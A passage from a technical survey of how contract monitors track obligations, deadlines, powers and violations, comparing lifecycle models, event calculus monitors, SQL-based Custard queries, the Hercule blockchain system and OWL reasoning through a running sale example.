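Their model is based on the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods. Under Article 48, a seller may sometimes correct a failure after the delivery date if this causes no unreasonable delay. Articles 47 and 63 let a buyer or a seller give the other party extra time. Trading partners often have reasons to allow late performance, since both gain if the contract succeeds and they may want to trade again.

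An obligation in this model has a time window. It opens at a "liveline", before which performance is too early, and closes at the deadline. If the debtor performs within the window, the obligation is fulfilled. If the deadline arrives first, the obligation goes into an intermediate state called deadline violation, which has two exits:

- deadline violation, and the debtor performs before the creditor denounces the failure → fulfilled
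- deadline violation, and the creditor denounces the failure before the debtor performs → violated

Denouncing a failure means formally declaring that the debtor has not complied. In the sale, the duty to pay would enter the deadline violation state at the end of day 45. If the supplier waits and the buyer pays on day 50, the duty is fulfilled. If the supplier denounces the failure on day 48, the duty is violated and the buyer can no longer fulfil it. A debtor given extra time is still performing the original obligation, not a new one.

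The liveline is for cases where early performance causes trouble. Suppose the buyer's warehouse has no space until day 6 and the supplier delivers on day 4. In the first version of the model, the buyer may react, for instance by charging for storage, but cannot denounce the delivery, and the obligation counts as fulfilled once day 6 comes. *Directed Deadline Obligations in Agent-Based Business Contracts* (Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, 2010) changed the model so that the buyer can denounce an early delivery until day 6, which makes the obligation permanently violated. That seems harsher than the convention's Article 52, which the paper cites in support of time windows. Article 52 says only that a buyer may take early goods or refuse them, and a supplier whose goods were refused on day 4 could presumably bring them back on day 6.

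Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira object to automatic violation because it applies the same rule to every missed deadline. A delivery one day late may be disastrous for one buyer and unimportant to another, and the parties may or may not trust each other. If violation automatically cancelled the contract, the monitor would end some deals that both sides wanted to save.

However, leaving the verdict to the creditor causes problems. Two buyers who behave identically can receive different verdicts because one supplier complained and the other did not. If the debtor never performs and the creditor never complains, the obligation stays in deadline violation indefinitely, because the model has no timer to end that state. The creditor may also not know about the violation. Akaichi and colleagues mention a duty to delete data within five years. The people described in the data may never find out that the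 deadline has passed, so they are unlikely to denounce anyone.

Denunciation also works badly for money debts. A supplier who denounces a late payment normally still wants the money, but in this model the old duty can no longer be fulfilled. The contract therefore needs another rule that creates a new duty to pay.

The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because the step into deadline violation is itself automatic. The monitor records the violation when the deadline arrives, whether or not the creditor complains, and keeps the record even after a late performance. A sample contract coded by Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira uses both this automatic step and one that depends on the creditor. A buyer who pays late owes an extra 10% as soon as the deadline passes, but if the supplier fails to deliver, the contract ends only once the buyer denounces the failure.

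This division of labour seems right for monitors in general. A monitor can report the missed deadline automatically and let the creditor choose among the consequences that the contract offers. In the four-state machine, the missed deadline is the violation, and the denunciation is the use of a power that the violation gives the creditor.

A further rule is needed for cases where the debtor and the creditor act at the same time step. The logical definitions count one event as "before" another even if both happen at the same step, so if the buyer pays and the supplier denounces the failure in the same step, the duty is both fulfilled and violated. The published code uses stricter tests, and if it receives both records together, it reports neither fulfilment nor violation.

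### The same silence for a duty and for a power

A deadline can also apply to a party who has a choice and no duty. Bottoni, Labella and Pareschi (2021), in *A formal model for ledger management systems based on contracts and temporal logic*, give an example with deadlines of both types. Fred has car insurance with a company called SURE!, and a device in the car reports any damage. The procedure has four steps, each with a deadline:

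1. Fred files a claim and uploads the damage report.
2. SURE! makes an offer.
3. Fred accepts or rejects the offer.
4. If Fred has accepted, SURE! pays the refund and raises his premium.

Bottoni and colleagues represent the procedure as a state machine in which every missed deadline leads to its own final state. They label each final state as either honouring or breaching the contract. SURE! breaches the contract if it fails to make an offer or complete the last step in time. Fred does not breach it by failing to file a claim or answer the offer, though an unanswered offer becomes void.

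As in the sale, the effect of silence depends on whether the silent party had a duty or a power. SURE! had a duty to make an offer, while Fred had a power to accept one, and accepting would have put SURE! under a duty to pay. "Power" describes Fred's position better than "obligation" to respond, the term Bottoni and colleagues use. He can discharge that obligation by accepting, rejecting or letting the deadline pass, so it rules out nothing he might do.

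A power therefore needs a machine of its own:

| Position | Holder acts in time | Holder is silent at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The instance becomes fulfilled | The instance becomes violated |
| Power | The contract state changes as the rule provides | The power lapses without a violation |

The contract must also specify what happens when a power lapses. Fred's silence ends the offer, and SURE! owes nothing. In the sale, however, the buyer's silence starts the duty to pay. A monitor that treated every missed deadline as a violation would wrongly report that the buyer was in breach on day 15.

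Chopra and Singh also give powers a separate lifecycle, in which a power cannot be violated. This lifecycle has a small gap, because no event closes a power that becomes available but goes unused. In Custard, a power expires if the condition for having it can no longer occur. The buyer's power to reject depends on delivery, which took place on day 8, so leaving the power unused does not make it expire. Anyone using Custard would have to define acceptance separately, as a delivery with no rejection in the next seven days.

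The insurance example also shows that "active" can hide partial performance. To make a valid claim, Fred must file the claim and upload the report. If he has done only one of these when time runs out, the final state is the same as if he had done neither. Bottoni and colleagues therefore derive a second, more detailed machine with intermediate states, such as one in which Fred has filed the claim but not yet uploaded the report. A monitor of the sale might also need to record that a buyer has paid £250 of £500 while the duty to pay is still active.

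Neither machine allows for late performance, because no transition leaves a final state. If SURE! sends the refund one day after the deadline, the result is still a breach, and the model needs another contract or an alternative path to handle the late payment.

### What "expired" means

The remaining lifecycle comes from *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which proposes contracts for agents built on large language models. Each contract sets criteria for success, a maximum duration and budgets for resources such as tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A contract is first drafted, then becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated (cancelled from outside).

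These states apply to a whole contract rather than a single obligation. To compare them with the other lifecycles, one can treat "pay within 30 days" as the agent's task, with a duration of 30 days from day 15. The table shows how each lifecycle would classify the case of a buyer who has not paid by the end of day 45 and pays on day 50. Where a model lets the drafter choose whether the duty to pay continues after its deadline, the table assumes that it does.

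| Lifecycle | States or events | End of day 45, no payment | Day 50, payment | Meaning of "expired" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state machine | Active, fulfilled, violated, expired | Violated | Still violated, with the debt settled in a second field | The duty ended with neither fulfilment nor violation |
| Oren and colleagues | Active, violated, fulfilled, unfulfilled | Violated | Fulfilled | The obligation is no longer in force, for whatever reason |
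| Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira | Inactive, active, pending (the window is open), liveline violation, deadline violation, fulfilled, violated | Deadline violation | Fulfilled, unless the supplier has already denounced the failure | No such state |
| Chopra and Singh | Created, detached, discharged, expired, violated | Violated | Still violated, and not discharged | The triggering condition can no longer occur |
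| Ye and Tan | Drafted, active, fulfilled, violated, expired, terminated | Expired | No change, because the contract has ended | The allotted duration has run out |

The last column matters when combining records from different systems. Suppose a company counts its "expired" obligations. Under Oren and colleagues' definition, the count includes every invoice that a customer paid on time, because payment ends the obligation. Under Chopra and Singh's, it includes deals in which payment never fell due, for example because the buyer rejected the goods. Under Ye and Tan's, it consists of missed deadlines, which count as violations in the other three lifecycles that use the word. Ye and Tan's closest state for a duty that the parties have called off is "terminated".

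Ye and Tan are inconsistent about when a contract is VIOLATED and when it is EXPIRED. In their prose, VIOLATED means that the agent breached a resource or time constraint before it met the success criteria, and EXPIRED means that it exceeded the duration. The duration is the only time limit in the formal definition, so a contract that runs over time fits both descriptions. Yet they state that every contract reaches exactly one terminal state. Their table of guard conditions, the tests that permit each transition, is clearer. An exhausted resource budget leads to VIOLATED, and elapsed time leads to EXPIRED. The entry for day 45 in the comparison follows those conditions.

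This lifecycle does not include late performance because the agent cannot finish late. An outside program checks the elapsed time before each action and halts an agent that has exceeded its time limit. The supplier in the sale has no such control over the buyer and will usually prefer a late payment to none.

Even the guard conditions can overlap. The outside program gets the token count for a call to the language model only after the call ends, so a single long call could return a finished answer after exceeding both the token budget and the time limit. The conditions for FULFILLED, VIOLATED and EXPIRED would then all be true. FULFILLED is excluded because the prose definition requires success within all the constraints, but the conditions do not determine which of the other two states applies. Ye and Tan's experiments do not resolve this, as they mainly concern resource budgets, such as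 a token budget and an iteration limit that together cut token use by 90% in a code-review task.

A program that must report exactly one state therefore has to test the conditions in a fixed order. If it records events instead, as in Custard, it can report that the agent exceeded both limits.

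## Updating contract state as events and timers arrive

A lifecycle lists the possible state changes, and a monitor must determine from the log which of them have occurred. Farrell and colleagues, and several later groups, do this with the event calculus.

### Events, fluents and persistence

Kowalski and Sergot (1986) introduced the event calculus in *A logic-based calculus of events* as a way to reason about change in a logic programming language. The event calculus starts from events and the periods they begin and end, whereas the older situation calculus describes the world as a series of snapshots, with actions leading from one to the next.

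An event happens at a point in time, such as the delivery on day 8. A fluent is a property that can hold for a period, such as "the buyer can reject the goods". Each contract has its own "initiates" rules, which specify which events start a fluent, and "terminates" rules, which specify which events end one. Rules can have conditions. For example, a rejection might have an effect only if the buyer can still reject.

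The remaining definitions are the same for every contract. Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues (2012), in *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications*, use a simple version:

HoldsAt(F, T) ← Initiates(E, F, T₁) ∧ T₁ < T ∧ ¬Clipped(T₁, F, T)

Clipped(T₁, F, T) ← Terminates(E, F, T₂) ∧ T₁ < T₂ ∧ T₂ < T

The arrow means "if". A fluent F holds at time T if some event started it at an earlier time T₁ and no event ended it between T₁ and T. Fluents therefore persist by default. If the duty to deliver starts on day 0, it holds on days 1, 2 and 3 without further log entries, and nobody has to write a rule that a phone call on day 2 leaves it unchanged.

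The sign ¬ stands for "negation as failure", which means that the program treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it. A monitor can therefore infer that the duty to deliver still holds if no recorded event has ended it.

### The mail service contract in code

Farrell and colleagues wrote their event calculus in XML and called it ecXML. Their Java program, the Event Calculus State Tracking Architecture, loads a contract written in ecXML, receives events such as payments from other systems, and adds its own timer events. Users can query the contract's state as of any time up to the present.

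The billing part of the mail service agreement needs only a few rules, which read as follows in plain English:

- When a daily charge arrives, add it to the running total.
- When the monthly billing timer fires, create an instance of o1, the customer's duty to pay the fixed fee plus the running total. Set the total to zero.
- When an instance of o1 is a month old, its own timer fires.
- When that timer fires, start r1, the provider's power to end the service.

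Suppose the fixed fee is $40 and the first month's extra charges come to $10. At the end of month 1, the billing timer creates the first instance of o1, a duty to pay $50 by the end of month 2. If the customer pays, the log receives a fulfilment event with that instance's number, and the instance ends. A timer in ecXML shares its name with a fluent and runs while the fluent holds, so the payment also stops the timer. If the customer doesn't pay, the timer fires at the end of month 2 and the provider gains the power to end the service. The billing timer also fires then, creating a second instance of o1 for the next bill.

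When more than one bill is unpaid, the instance numbers identify which one a fulfilment event settles. A "terminates" rule in ecXML, however, ends every instance of the relation it names, so Farrell and colleagues use such rules only where a single instance can exist at a time.

Persistence can also have effects that the drafter did not intend. None of the rules Farrell and colleagues print for this contract ends r1, so if a customer pays a week late, the provider still has the power to end the service. This is compatible with the contract's wording, which says only that the provider may terminate if the customer fails to pay on time, but it might surprise a customer who has since paid.

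Because o1 and r1 are only labels, the program does not treat an unpaid bill as a violation. The printed rules only attach a consequence to the timer. Users can summarize the contract's state by defining named states as combinations of fluents. For example, the mail contract is in its "normal" state when the service is available and the provider has no power to end it or to block incoming mail.

Besides tracking real events, the program can accept speculative ones and later retract them. A supplier could use this on day 30 of the sale to see what would happen if the buyer never paid. The program can also count violated obligations across a group of contracts and notify a manager when the total exceeds a chosen limit. Farrell and colleagues report that the program ran extremely efficiently, but they give no measurements.

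### Running the sale from day 0 to day 45

The same approach works for the sale. In the rules below, "start" and "end" stand for "initiates" and "terminates", and "timer" makes the monitor generate an event later. For brevity, the rules cover a single order and assume that every payment is for the full price.

```
Rule 1   order, on day t
           start active(deliver)
           timer delivery_due at the end of day t + 10

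Rule 2   delivery, on day t
           if active(deliver):
             end active(deliver), start fulfilled(deliver)
           start can_reject
           timer rejection_over at the end of day t + 7

Rule 3   delivery_due
           if active(deliver):
             end active(deliver), start violated(deliver)

Rule 4   rejection
           if can_reject:
             end can_reject, start rejected

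Rule 5   rejection_over, on day t
           if can_reject:
             end can_reject, start accepted
           if can_reject and paid:
             start fulfilled(pay)
           if can_reject and not paid:
             start active(pay)
             timer payment_due at the end of day t + 30

Rule 6   payment
           start paid
           if active(pay):
             end active(pay), start fulfilled(pay)

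Rule 7   payment_due
           if active(pay):
             end active(pay), start violated(pay)
```

Every condition refers to the state just before the event. This has to be explicit because published versions of the event calculus differ. In Farrell and colleagues' definitions, a fluent already holds at the moment it starts and no longer holds at the moment it ends. In Bragaglia and colleagues' definitions, it does not yet hold at the moment it starts and still holds at the moment it ends. Rules 2 to 7 test fluents that they also change, so they must use the old values. The monthly mail bill must also use the old value, because it includes the running total and then resets it.

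If the buyer never pays, the monitor processes five events.

| Time | Event | Rule | Contract state afterwards | Timers still to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | order | 1 | active(deliver) | Day 10 |
| Day 8 | delivery | 2 | fulfilled(deliver), can_reject | Days 10 and 15 |
| End of day 10 | delivery_due | 3, no effect | fulfilled(deliver), can_reject | Day 15 |
| End of day 15 | rejection_over | 5 | fulfilled(deliver), accepted, active(pay) | Day 45 |
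| End of day 45 | payment_due | 7 | fulfilled(deliver), accepted, violated(pay) | None |

The parties caused only the first two events, and the monitor generated the others. The timer on day 10 has no effect because the duty to deliver is no longer active by then. On day 15, the buyer still has the power to reject, so the timer ends that power and starts the duty to pay.

Other histories use the same rules:

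- **The buyer rejects on day 12.** Rule 4 ends the power to reject. The timer on day 15 then finds nothing to do, and the duty to pay never starts.
- **The buyer sends a rejection on day 16.** The log records the message, but the condition in Rule 4 is false and the contract state does not change.
- **The buyer pays on day 40.** Rule 6 marks the duty as fulfilled, and the timer on day 45 has no effect.
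- **The buyer pays on day 50.** Rule 6 adds "paid", and "violated(pay)" persists because no rule ends it. The state now contains both facts about the late payment, as the two-field record in the previous section does.

Rule 5 checks for past payments to handle the case from the previous section in which the buyer pays on day 10. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, borrow the term "preemptive" for a duty that an earlier act can satisfy. Their system handles only duties that an earlier act cannot satisfy, although they sketch how to extend it to preemptive ones.

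### Storing periods instead of recomputing them

A basic event calculus program answers questions by working backwards. To find out whether the duty to pay is active on day 30, it looks for an event that started the duty and finds the timer on day 15. Rule 5 has a condition, so the program must check whether the buyer could still reject on day 15, which it traces back to the delivery on day 8. It must also search for events that might have ended either fluent.

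A program that answers each query by searching the event log can add an event with almost no computation, but it starts every search from scratch. That is acceptable for a lawyer who asks one question about a closed case, whereas a monitor has to update the whole contract state after each event. Even if each update read the log only once, processing 6,000 events would require reading about 18 million entries.

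Most of this work is unnecessary because a new event usually changes only a few fluents. Bragaglia and colleagues credit Chittaro and Montanari with identifying this problem and addressing it with the Cached Event Calculus, which stores the longest unbroken periods during which each fluent holds and updates only those that a new event affects. For the sale, the stored periods change as follows.

| After the event on | Periods that have ended | Periods still open |
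|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | None | active(deliver) from day 0 |
| Day 8 | active(deliver), days 0 to 8 | fulfilled(deliver) and can_reject from day 8 |
| Day 15 | The above, and can_reject, days 8 to 15 | fulfilled(deliver) from day 8; accepted and active(pay) from day 15 |
| Day 45 | The above, and active(pay), days 15 to 45 | fulfilled(deliver) from day 8; accepted from day 15; violated(pay) from day 45 |

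To check day 30, the monitor now only has to find a stored period of active(pay) that includes day 30.

The Reactive Event Calculus (REC) uses the same idea. In *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus*, Chesani, Mello and colleagues built it on SCIFF, a logic programming system that compares a log with expectations about which events should or should not occur. When an event starts a fluent, REC records a period with an unknown end and adds an expectation for an event that will end it. When that event arrives, its time becomes the end of the period.

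### Sound and irrevocable answers

Because they used SCIFF, Chesani and colleagues could prove that REC is sound and complete, meaning that it derives every answer that follows from the rules and the log, and no others. In their later article, they criticise earlier tools, including Farrell and colleagues' Java program, for lacking the formal definition needed for such proofs. But soundness does not protect against mistakes in the rules. If someone typed 40 instead of 30 in Rule 5, a sound program would get the payment date wrong every time.

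They also proved that REC's answers are irrevocable. A new event can end an open period or start a new one after the latest time in the log, but it cannot change a period that has ended or insert one into the past. Once the sale's monitor has recorded violated(pay) from day 45, no later event can remove that record. This matters if people act on the monitor's output, for instance by ending a service.

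The proof assumes that events arrive in the order in which they happened, so it does not cover records that arrive late. It also places three conditions on the rules:

- No rule has a condition that a fluent does not hold.
- A rule that starts a fluent must specify it completely, with no blanks to fill in later.
- Conditions refer only to the present or the past.

The first condition excludes a common textbook example, a light switch that turns the light on if it is not on already. It also excludes Rule 5, which tests for "not paid". An easy repair is to have Rule 5 test instead for a new fluent, "unpaid", which starts with the order and ends with the payment. This may no longer be necessary, since Bragaglia and colleagues do not mention negation when they later describe the guarantee for rules that depend only on the present and past.

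Chesani and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a husband who has promised his wife that he will get food for dinner, without specifying which food. He buys pizza at time 20, remembers that she doesn't like it, and buys chicken at time 30. The promise could have been about pizza, in which case he kept it at time 20, about chicken, in which case he kept it at time 30, or about some other food, in which case he has not kept it. A complete program returns all three answers. If the wife complains at time 20 because the monitor has reported that pizza fulfilled the promise, she may have to reconsider at time 30.

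Bragaglia and colleagues report that the SCIFF version, which provides these guarantees, is slow on long logs, partly because it has to keep the start and end times of all periods consistent. They therefore also wrote a lighter version in the programming language Prolog. It is fast because it updates its stored periods directly, but they concede that it is difficult to prove formal properties of such a program. Chesani and colleagues, most of them the same people, state that the two versions can be proved equivalent, but they do not include a proof. For now, it seems safest to treat the formal guarantees as applying only to the SCIFF version.

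Montali, Maggi and colleagues, in *Monitoring Business Constraints with the Event Calculus*, use a lightweight version of this kind for business processes. Their monitor tracks each instance of a constraint separately and continues after a violation. They contrast it with approaches that treat a violation as a logical contradiction and therefore stop at the first one. A monitor for the sale also has to continue after a violation, because a supplier who delivers late can still become entitled to payment.

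### Telling the monitor what time it is

REC updates its stored periods only when an event arrives. Chesani, Mello and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Time-Aware Social Commitments with Reactive Event Calculus* that it cannot track passing time by itself, so an outside clock has to send it "tick" events.

Under their violation rule, an active duty becomes violated when any event arrives after its deadline. Without ticks, a buyer who misses the deadline on day 45 would still appear to have an active duty on day 46. If the next event in the log is an unrelated order on day 60, the monitor records the violation from day 60. Chesani and colleagues suggest setting an alarm to go off one instant after the deadline, which closely resembles Farrell and colleagues' timers. The sale would need only three alarms, whereas a daily tick would add more than 40 events.

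A late tick can change a monitor's result as well as delay it. In Chesani and colleagues' main example, John rents a car from day 10 to day 20. It breaks down on day 13, and the agency must replace it by day 15 but does so on day 18. The contract gives John $20 per day of delay, so he should receive $60. The rule that grants this sum applies when the replacement arrives, but only if the duty to replace the car is already violated. If no event reaches the monitor on day 16 or 17, the replacement is the first event after the deadline, so it starts the violation. In REC, a fluent does not yet hold at the moment it starts. As the rules are printed, the condition would therefore be false and John would never be owed the $60.

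Farrell and colleagues' timers also suit the mail contract because they can recur. Chesani and colleagues say their language cannot easily express duties that repeat at regular times, such as opening a gate every morning. They also assume that no two events happen at the same instant, and leave open which takes precedence if one event cancels a duty at exactly the moment another fulfils it. The rules for the sale avoid this problem at the deadline because the timer fires at the end of the day, after the monitor has processed any payment recorded on day 45.

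### How fast these monitors run

Chesani and colleagues report the most detailed figures, from tests of the Prolog version on a laptop with a 2 GHz processor. They simulated a rental agency with 200 customers, 15 contract clauses and 6,000 events. Their main measure was the longest processing time for any single event, because this limits how quickly events can safely follow one another.

They then repeated the test with more cars, each of which adds facts to the monitor's description of the world.

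| Cars | Time for all 6,000 events | Longest time for one event |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 277 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| 1,000 | 367 seconds | 0.31 seconds |
| 5,000 | 920 seconds | 0.65 seconds |
| 20,000 | 3,467 seconds | 2.49 seconds |

With 100 times as many cars, the total time was about 12.5 times as long. The last row averages 0.58 seconds per event, so that monitor would fall behind if more than about two events arrived per second. That wouldn't affect the sale, where the shortest deadline is seven days, but it could matter for a large web service.

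In a separate test, increasing the number of clauses by factors of up to 50 did not significantly change the running time. The extra clauses were slight variations on the original contract, so the result may not hold for 50 different contracts whose clauses refer to one another.

The time per event also increased as the log grew, because the program keeps every event and every period. Chesani and colleagues suggest discarding old events but had not tried it. This would probably work for paid, undisputed orders, as long as the monitor keeps the final verdicts.

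Chesani and colleagues report that the SCIFF version took 2.85 seconds for a single customer's rental, in which a car broke down and the agency replaced it late. At its speed in the 200-car test, the Prolog version would process about 60 events in that time, though this comparison is rough because the examples and computers differ.

Bragaglia and colleagues compared their Prolog version with the Cached Event Calculus, using ten rules and randomly generated events, some out of order. Their version was faster by several orders of magnitude. The test used only four event types and three fluents, fewer than the sale contract has, so it shows little about how either program would handle a real agreement.

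## Finding missed deadlines by querying stored records

The monitors in the previous section keep a contract state and update it whenever an event arrives or a timer expires. Another approach stores only the events and works out the state of each obligation when someone asks for it. A company that already keeps its orders, deliveries and payments in a database could monitor its contracts this way without building a second record of who owes what.

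In Chopra and Singh's language Custard, the user describes the event tables and the norms, and a compiler generates one SQL query for each lifecycle event of each norm. For example, one query lists discharged commitments and another lists violated ones. The violation query is the hard one to get right, because a table of payments has no rows for payments that nobody made.

### The payment duty in Custard

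Each type of event has its own table. A row stands for one event and includes a timestamp and a key that identifies it. For the sale, the tables and the buyer's duty to pay could look like this:

```
schema
  Ordered(buyerID, supplierID, orderID, price)   key orderID  time t
  Delivered(supplierID, buyerID, orderID)        key orderID  time t
  Rejected(buyerID, supplierID, orderID)         key orderID  time t
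  Paid(buyerID, supplierID, orderID, amount)     key orderID  time t

commitment PayForGoods buyerID to supplierID
  create     Ordered
  detach     Delivered except Rejected[0, Delivered+8]
  discharge  Paid[0, Delivered+38]
```

The clauses specify the events that create the commitment, detach it (making payment due) and discharge it. An unconditional norm needs no "detach" clause. In this example, the "detach" clause expresses acceptance as a delivery that the buyer does not reject in time.

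A time window in square brackets includes its start but excludes its end. The goods arrive on day 8, so "Delivered+8" is day 16, and the buyer can reject them until the end of day 15. "Delivered+38" is day 46, so a payment on day 45 is on time. If the drafter had written "+7" and "+37", the buyer would have one day less in both cases. The generated SQL adds whole days to a full date and time, so a delivery at 2 p.m. would produce a deadline at 2 p.m.

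The query uses the shared order number to match each payment to its order. Because this number is also the key of the payments table, each order can have only one payment. A supplier that accepts instalments would need a separate payment number as the key and a "discharge" clause that adds up the amounts.

By Custard's definitions, the queries would eventually return the following results for an order on day 0 and a delivery on day 8. "Day 16" and "day 46" mean the first moment of those days.

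| What the buyer does | Lifecycle events and their dates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Created day 0, detached day 16, violated day 46 |
| Pays on day 40 | Created day 0, detached day 16, discharged day 40 |
| Pays on day 10 | Created day 0, discharged day 10, detached day 16 |
| Rejects the goods on day 12 | Created day 0, expired day 12 |
| Pays on day 50 | Created day 0, detached day 16, violated day 46 |

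If the supplier never delivers, the commitment to pay never expires, because the clause sets no time limit on delivery. The drafter could add one by giving "Delivered" its own time window.

### Giving a date to something that did not happen

The simplest query for unpaid orders lists every accepted delivery with no matching row in the payments table. On day 30, it would report the buyer's order as a violation, although the buyer has until day 45 to pay.

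Chopra and Singh illustrate the mistake with the expression X except E[0, 100], which means that X occurs and no matching E occurs from time 0 up to time 100. Suppose X has occurred and a naive query runs at time 50, when no E is on record. The query reports that "X except E" has occurred. If E then occurs at time 55, a later query will contradict that answer.

Their solution is to give the non-occurrence a time of its own. For an expression X except E[l, d], definition D9 in their paper distinguishes two cases:

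- If no matching E occurs before d, the non-occurrence has the time d.
- If a matching E occurs too early, at some time b before l, the non-occurrence has the time b.

The whole expression then takes the later of that time and the time of X. In the example, "X except E" has the time 100. The generated queries return only results whose time is before the present, so a query at time 50 returns nothing. After E occurs at 55, the first case no longer applies, and the expression never produces a result.

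A parallel definition, D10, covers windows that end a set time after another event, as the payment window does. In simplified form, the query for violated payment duties is:

```
SELECT  orderID, delivered + 38 AS violated_on
FROM    deliveries
WHERE   no rejection of this order before delivered + 8
  AND   no payment for this order before delivered + 38
  AND   delivered + 38 < NOW
```

The last line replaces the timer and makes the violation date independent of when the query runs. A query on day 60 still dates the violation to day 46, whereas the event calculus monitor without clock ticks recorded it from day 60. However, nobody learns of the violation until someone runs the query, so a supplier that wants an alarm still has to schedule one.

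How to treat an early event depends on the table's keys. In the earlier example, the supplier must not deliver before day 6 but delivers on day 4. If the keys allow only one delivery per order, no delivery can now fall inside the window, so it makes sense to date the violation to day 4. If they allow several, the supplier could deliver again on day 6, and the definitions would then count the duty as both discharged and violated.

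Chopra and Singh require an event on the left-hand side of "except" so that a query over a finite database has a finite answer. Without that event, a query for deliveries that never happened would have infinitely many answers.

Sums raise a similar problem. A buyer who has paid £500 in instalments by day 20 might receive a £100 refund on day 25, and the total would fall below the price again. Custard therefore dates a sum to the end of its window. This avoids having to withdraw a verdict, but a buyer who pays by instalments has to wait until day 46 for confirmation, even if there is no refund.

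Custard's main practical benefit is that nobody has to write the SQL by hand. A norm that takes four lines in Custard can require a query dozens of lines long, with several levels of nesting, for one type of lifecycle event. Chopra and Singh give no figures for how fast the queries run.

### A violation query without a clock

A query for missed deadlines can easily omit the comparison with the current time. *Hercule* (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2021) applies a similar norm language to blockchains, which are shared records that several parties can add to but cannot alter unnoticed. The system, also called Hercule, uses the blockchain platform Hyperledger Fabric with CouchDB, a document database. It stores all the events of one transaction in a single document, called a history. For each state of a norm, it generates a small function that tests every history and outputs the ones that match.

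In the main example, a hospital commits to storing a patient's data. The patient's visit creates the commitment, the physician's record of the visit detaches it, and the hospital's storage of the record discharges it. The generated test finds a violation if the history contains a visit and a record but no storage. In the sample history, the physician makes the record at time 2 and the hospital stores it at time 3, so a query would report a violation only between those times.

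This commitment has no deadline, so one could say the hospital is never late. *Hercule*, an earlier paper on the system by the same three researchers (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2019), defines a norm as violated when it is detached and time limits have passed, so that nobody can discharge it any more. But its rule for generating a commitment's violated state omits the time limits and requires only that the commitment is detached and not discharged. Under that rule, the buyer in the sale would be in breach as soon as payment fell due.

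Adding a clock test to the function would probably not be enough. CouchDB can save work by applying a function only to documents that are new or have changed since the last query, and a missed deadline does not change any document, so the stored result for the sale would stay the same on day 46. A better design would have the function output the deadline of each unpaid order and have the query compare it with the clock, as Custard does.

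Hercule shows that the query approach works well for a record shared by several parties. Christie and colleagues compare it to Bitcoin, which stores transactions but no balances, so each user adds up the relevant transactions. The blockchain in Hercule stores only events, and only the parties interested in a contract compute its state. These parties can also correct a badly written norm and reapply it to old events without changing the record. Christie and colleagues report that the system can process thousands of events per second.

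In *Supplementary Material*, Singh and Chopra describe a smaller test on another blockchain platform, R3 Corda. They compiled a commitment between a buyer and a seller into SQL queries and ran them on the seller's database. They note that the buyer's database would give identical results, because both parties observe the same events.

### What the stability theorem assumes

Chopra and Singh's stability theorem is meant to ensure that verdicts are never withdrawn. They call the contents of the event tables at a given time a model. A model M expands on a model L if M contains every row in L. By the theorem, if M expands on L, every result of any Custard expression in L is also a result in M.

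The proof goes through the definitions one at a time. For "except", it relies on the claim that L and M contain the same E events before the deadline d. The definition of expansion does not guarantee this, because it allows M to contain any additional rows, including ones with old timestamps.

A small counterexample uses the same window as before:

- L contains an X at time 10 and no E. The expression X except E[0, 100] has one result, with the time 100.
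- M contains the same X and also an E at time 55. The expression has no result.

M expands on L, but the result has disappeared. As stated, the theorem is therefore false.

The flaw does no harm in practice if L is the database at time 50, because the generated query leaves out results with a future time. But if L is the database at time 101 and the record of E arrives late, at time 102, the query at 101 returns a non-occurrence that a query at 103 no longer returns. In the sale, this happens if the buyer pays on day 44 and the bank's record reaches the supplier's database on day 47.

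The missing condition is that rows added after a query must have timestamps no earlier than the query. Chopra and Singh probably intend this, since they describe a model as all the observations up to some time. A database does not enforce this by itself, so whoever runs the monitor has to ensure it, for example by waiting for a while after each deadline before reporting.

Verdicts can still be withdrawn even when the store is complete up to the present, because one Custard norm can refer to another. Suppose the buyer pays on day 3, before the goods arrive, and a second norm takes effect if the buyer has not discharged the payment duty before day 5. The payment window ends 38 days after delivery, so the payment cannot count until a delivery is recorded. A query on day 6 therefore finds no discharge and reports that the second norm has taken effect. The goods arrive on day 8. By the printed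 definitions, the payment now counts as a discharge on day 3, so the condition that triggered the second norm no longer holds, although no record was late. Custard could avoid this by dating the discharge to day 8, the first day on which both payment and delivery had happened.

### When a missing record means "unknown"

A database query normally relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not on record as false. Some monitors use a language that makes the open-world assumption, under which a missing record means only that the fact could be true or false.

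The main example is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard for describing classes of things and the relations between them. Programs called reasoners can derive further facts from such a description. Fornara (2011), in *Specifying and Monitoring Obligations in Open Multiagent Systems using Semantic Web Technology*, shows why this is useful for contracts. If the description defines every bank transfer as a payment, a reasoner can conclude that a bank transfer fulfils a duty to pay, without a separate rule for it.

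Under the open-world assumption, an OWL reasoner cannot derive a missed deadline directly. If payment is due by day 45 and none is on record when that day ends, the reasoner does not infer that the buyer failed to pay, because the buyer may have made a payment that was not recorded. In *Representation and Monitoring of Commitments and Norms using OWL*, Fornara and Colombetti address this by applying a closed-world assumption to selected classes only.

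One approach attaches to each commitment a statement with a time window, such as "the buyer pays from day 16 up to, but not including, day 46". The statement can be true, false or undefined. One rule makes it true if the action occurs within the window. The first idea for the opposite rule was to make the statement false if the window ends and the statement is not true. This fails because the reasoner would need positive proof that the statement is not true. An operator meaning "it is known that" would solve the problem, but the only reasoner that supported one worked with a much weaker language.

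So they use a Java program, which repeats the following cycle:

1. It records the new time and any events since the last cycle.
2. It runs the reasoner, which derives all the consequences it can.
3. It asks the reasoner for every statement that is provably true, and defines a class called KIsTrue as exactly that list.

The missed-deadline rule then makes a statement false if its window has ended and it is not in KIsTrue. In the sale, the list from the day 45 cycle does not include the buyer's payment. Because KIsTrue is now a complete list, the reasoner can prove on day 46 that the payment statement is not in it. The reasoner then infers that the statement is false and the commitment is violated.

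In OWL, two names can refer to the same thing unless someone declares otherwise, so a name's absence from a list does not prove that the thing is absent. Fornara and Colombetti therefore assume that different names refer to different individuals.

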